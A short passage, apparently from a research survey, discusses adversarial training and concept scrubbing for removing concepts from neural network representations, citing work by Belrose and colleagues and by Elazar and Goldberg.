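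Adversarial training is still used mainly where the goal is to change the representation, as in the 2026 study of speaker recognition and in *TEMPER*. The main objection from interpretability research does not apply in these cases.

Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, but warn that a network might get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. If scrubbing works poorly in practice, they think the most promising direction may be better methods for specific models, including methods that change the training procedure. They cite Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial removal as one example.
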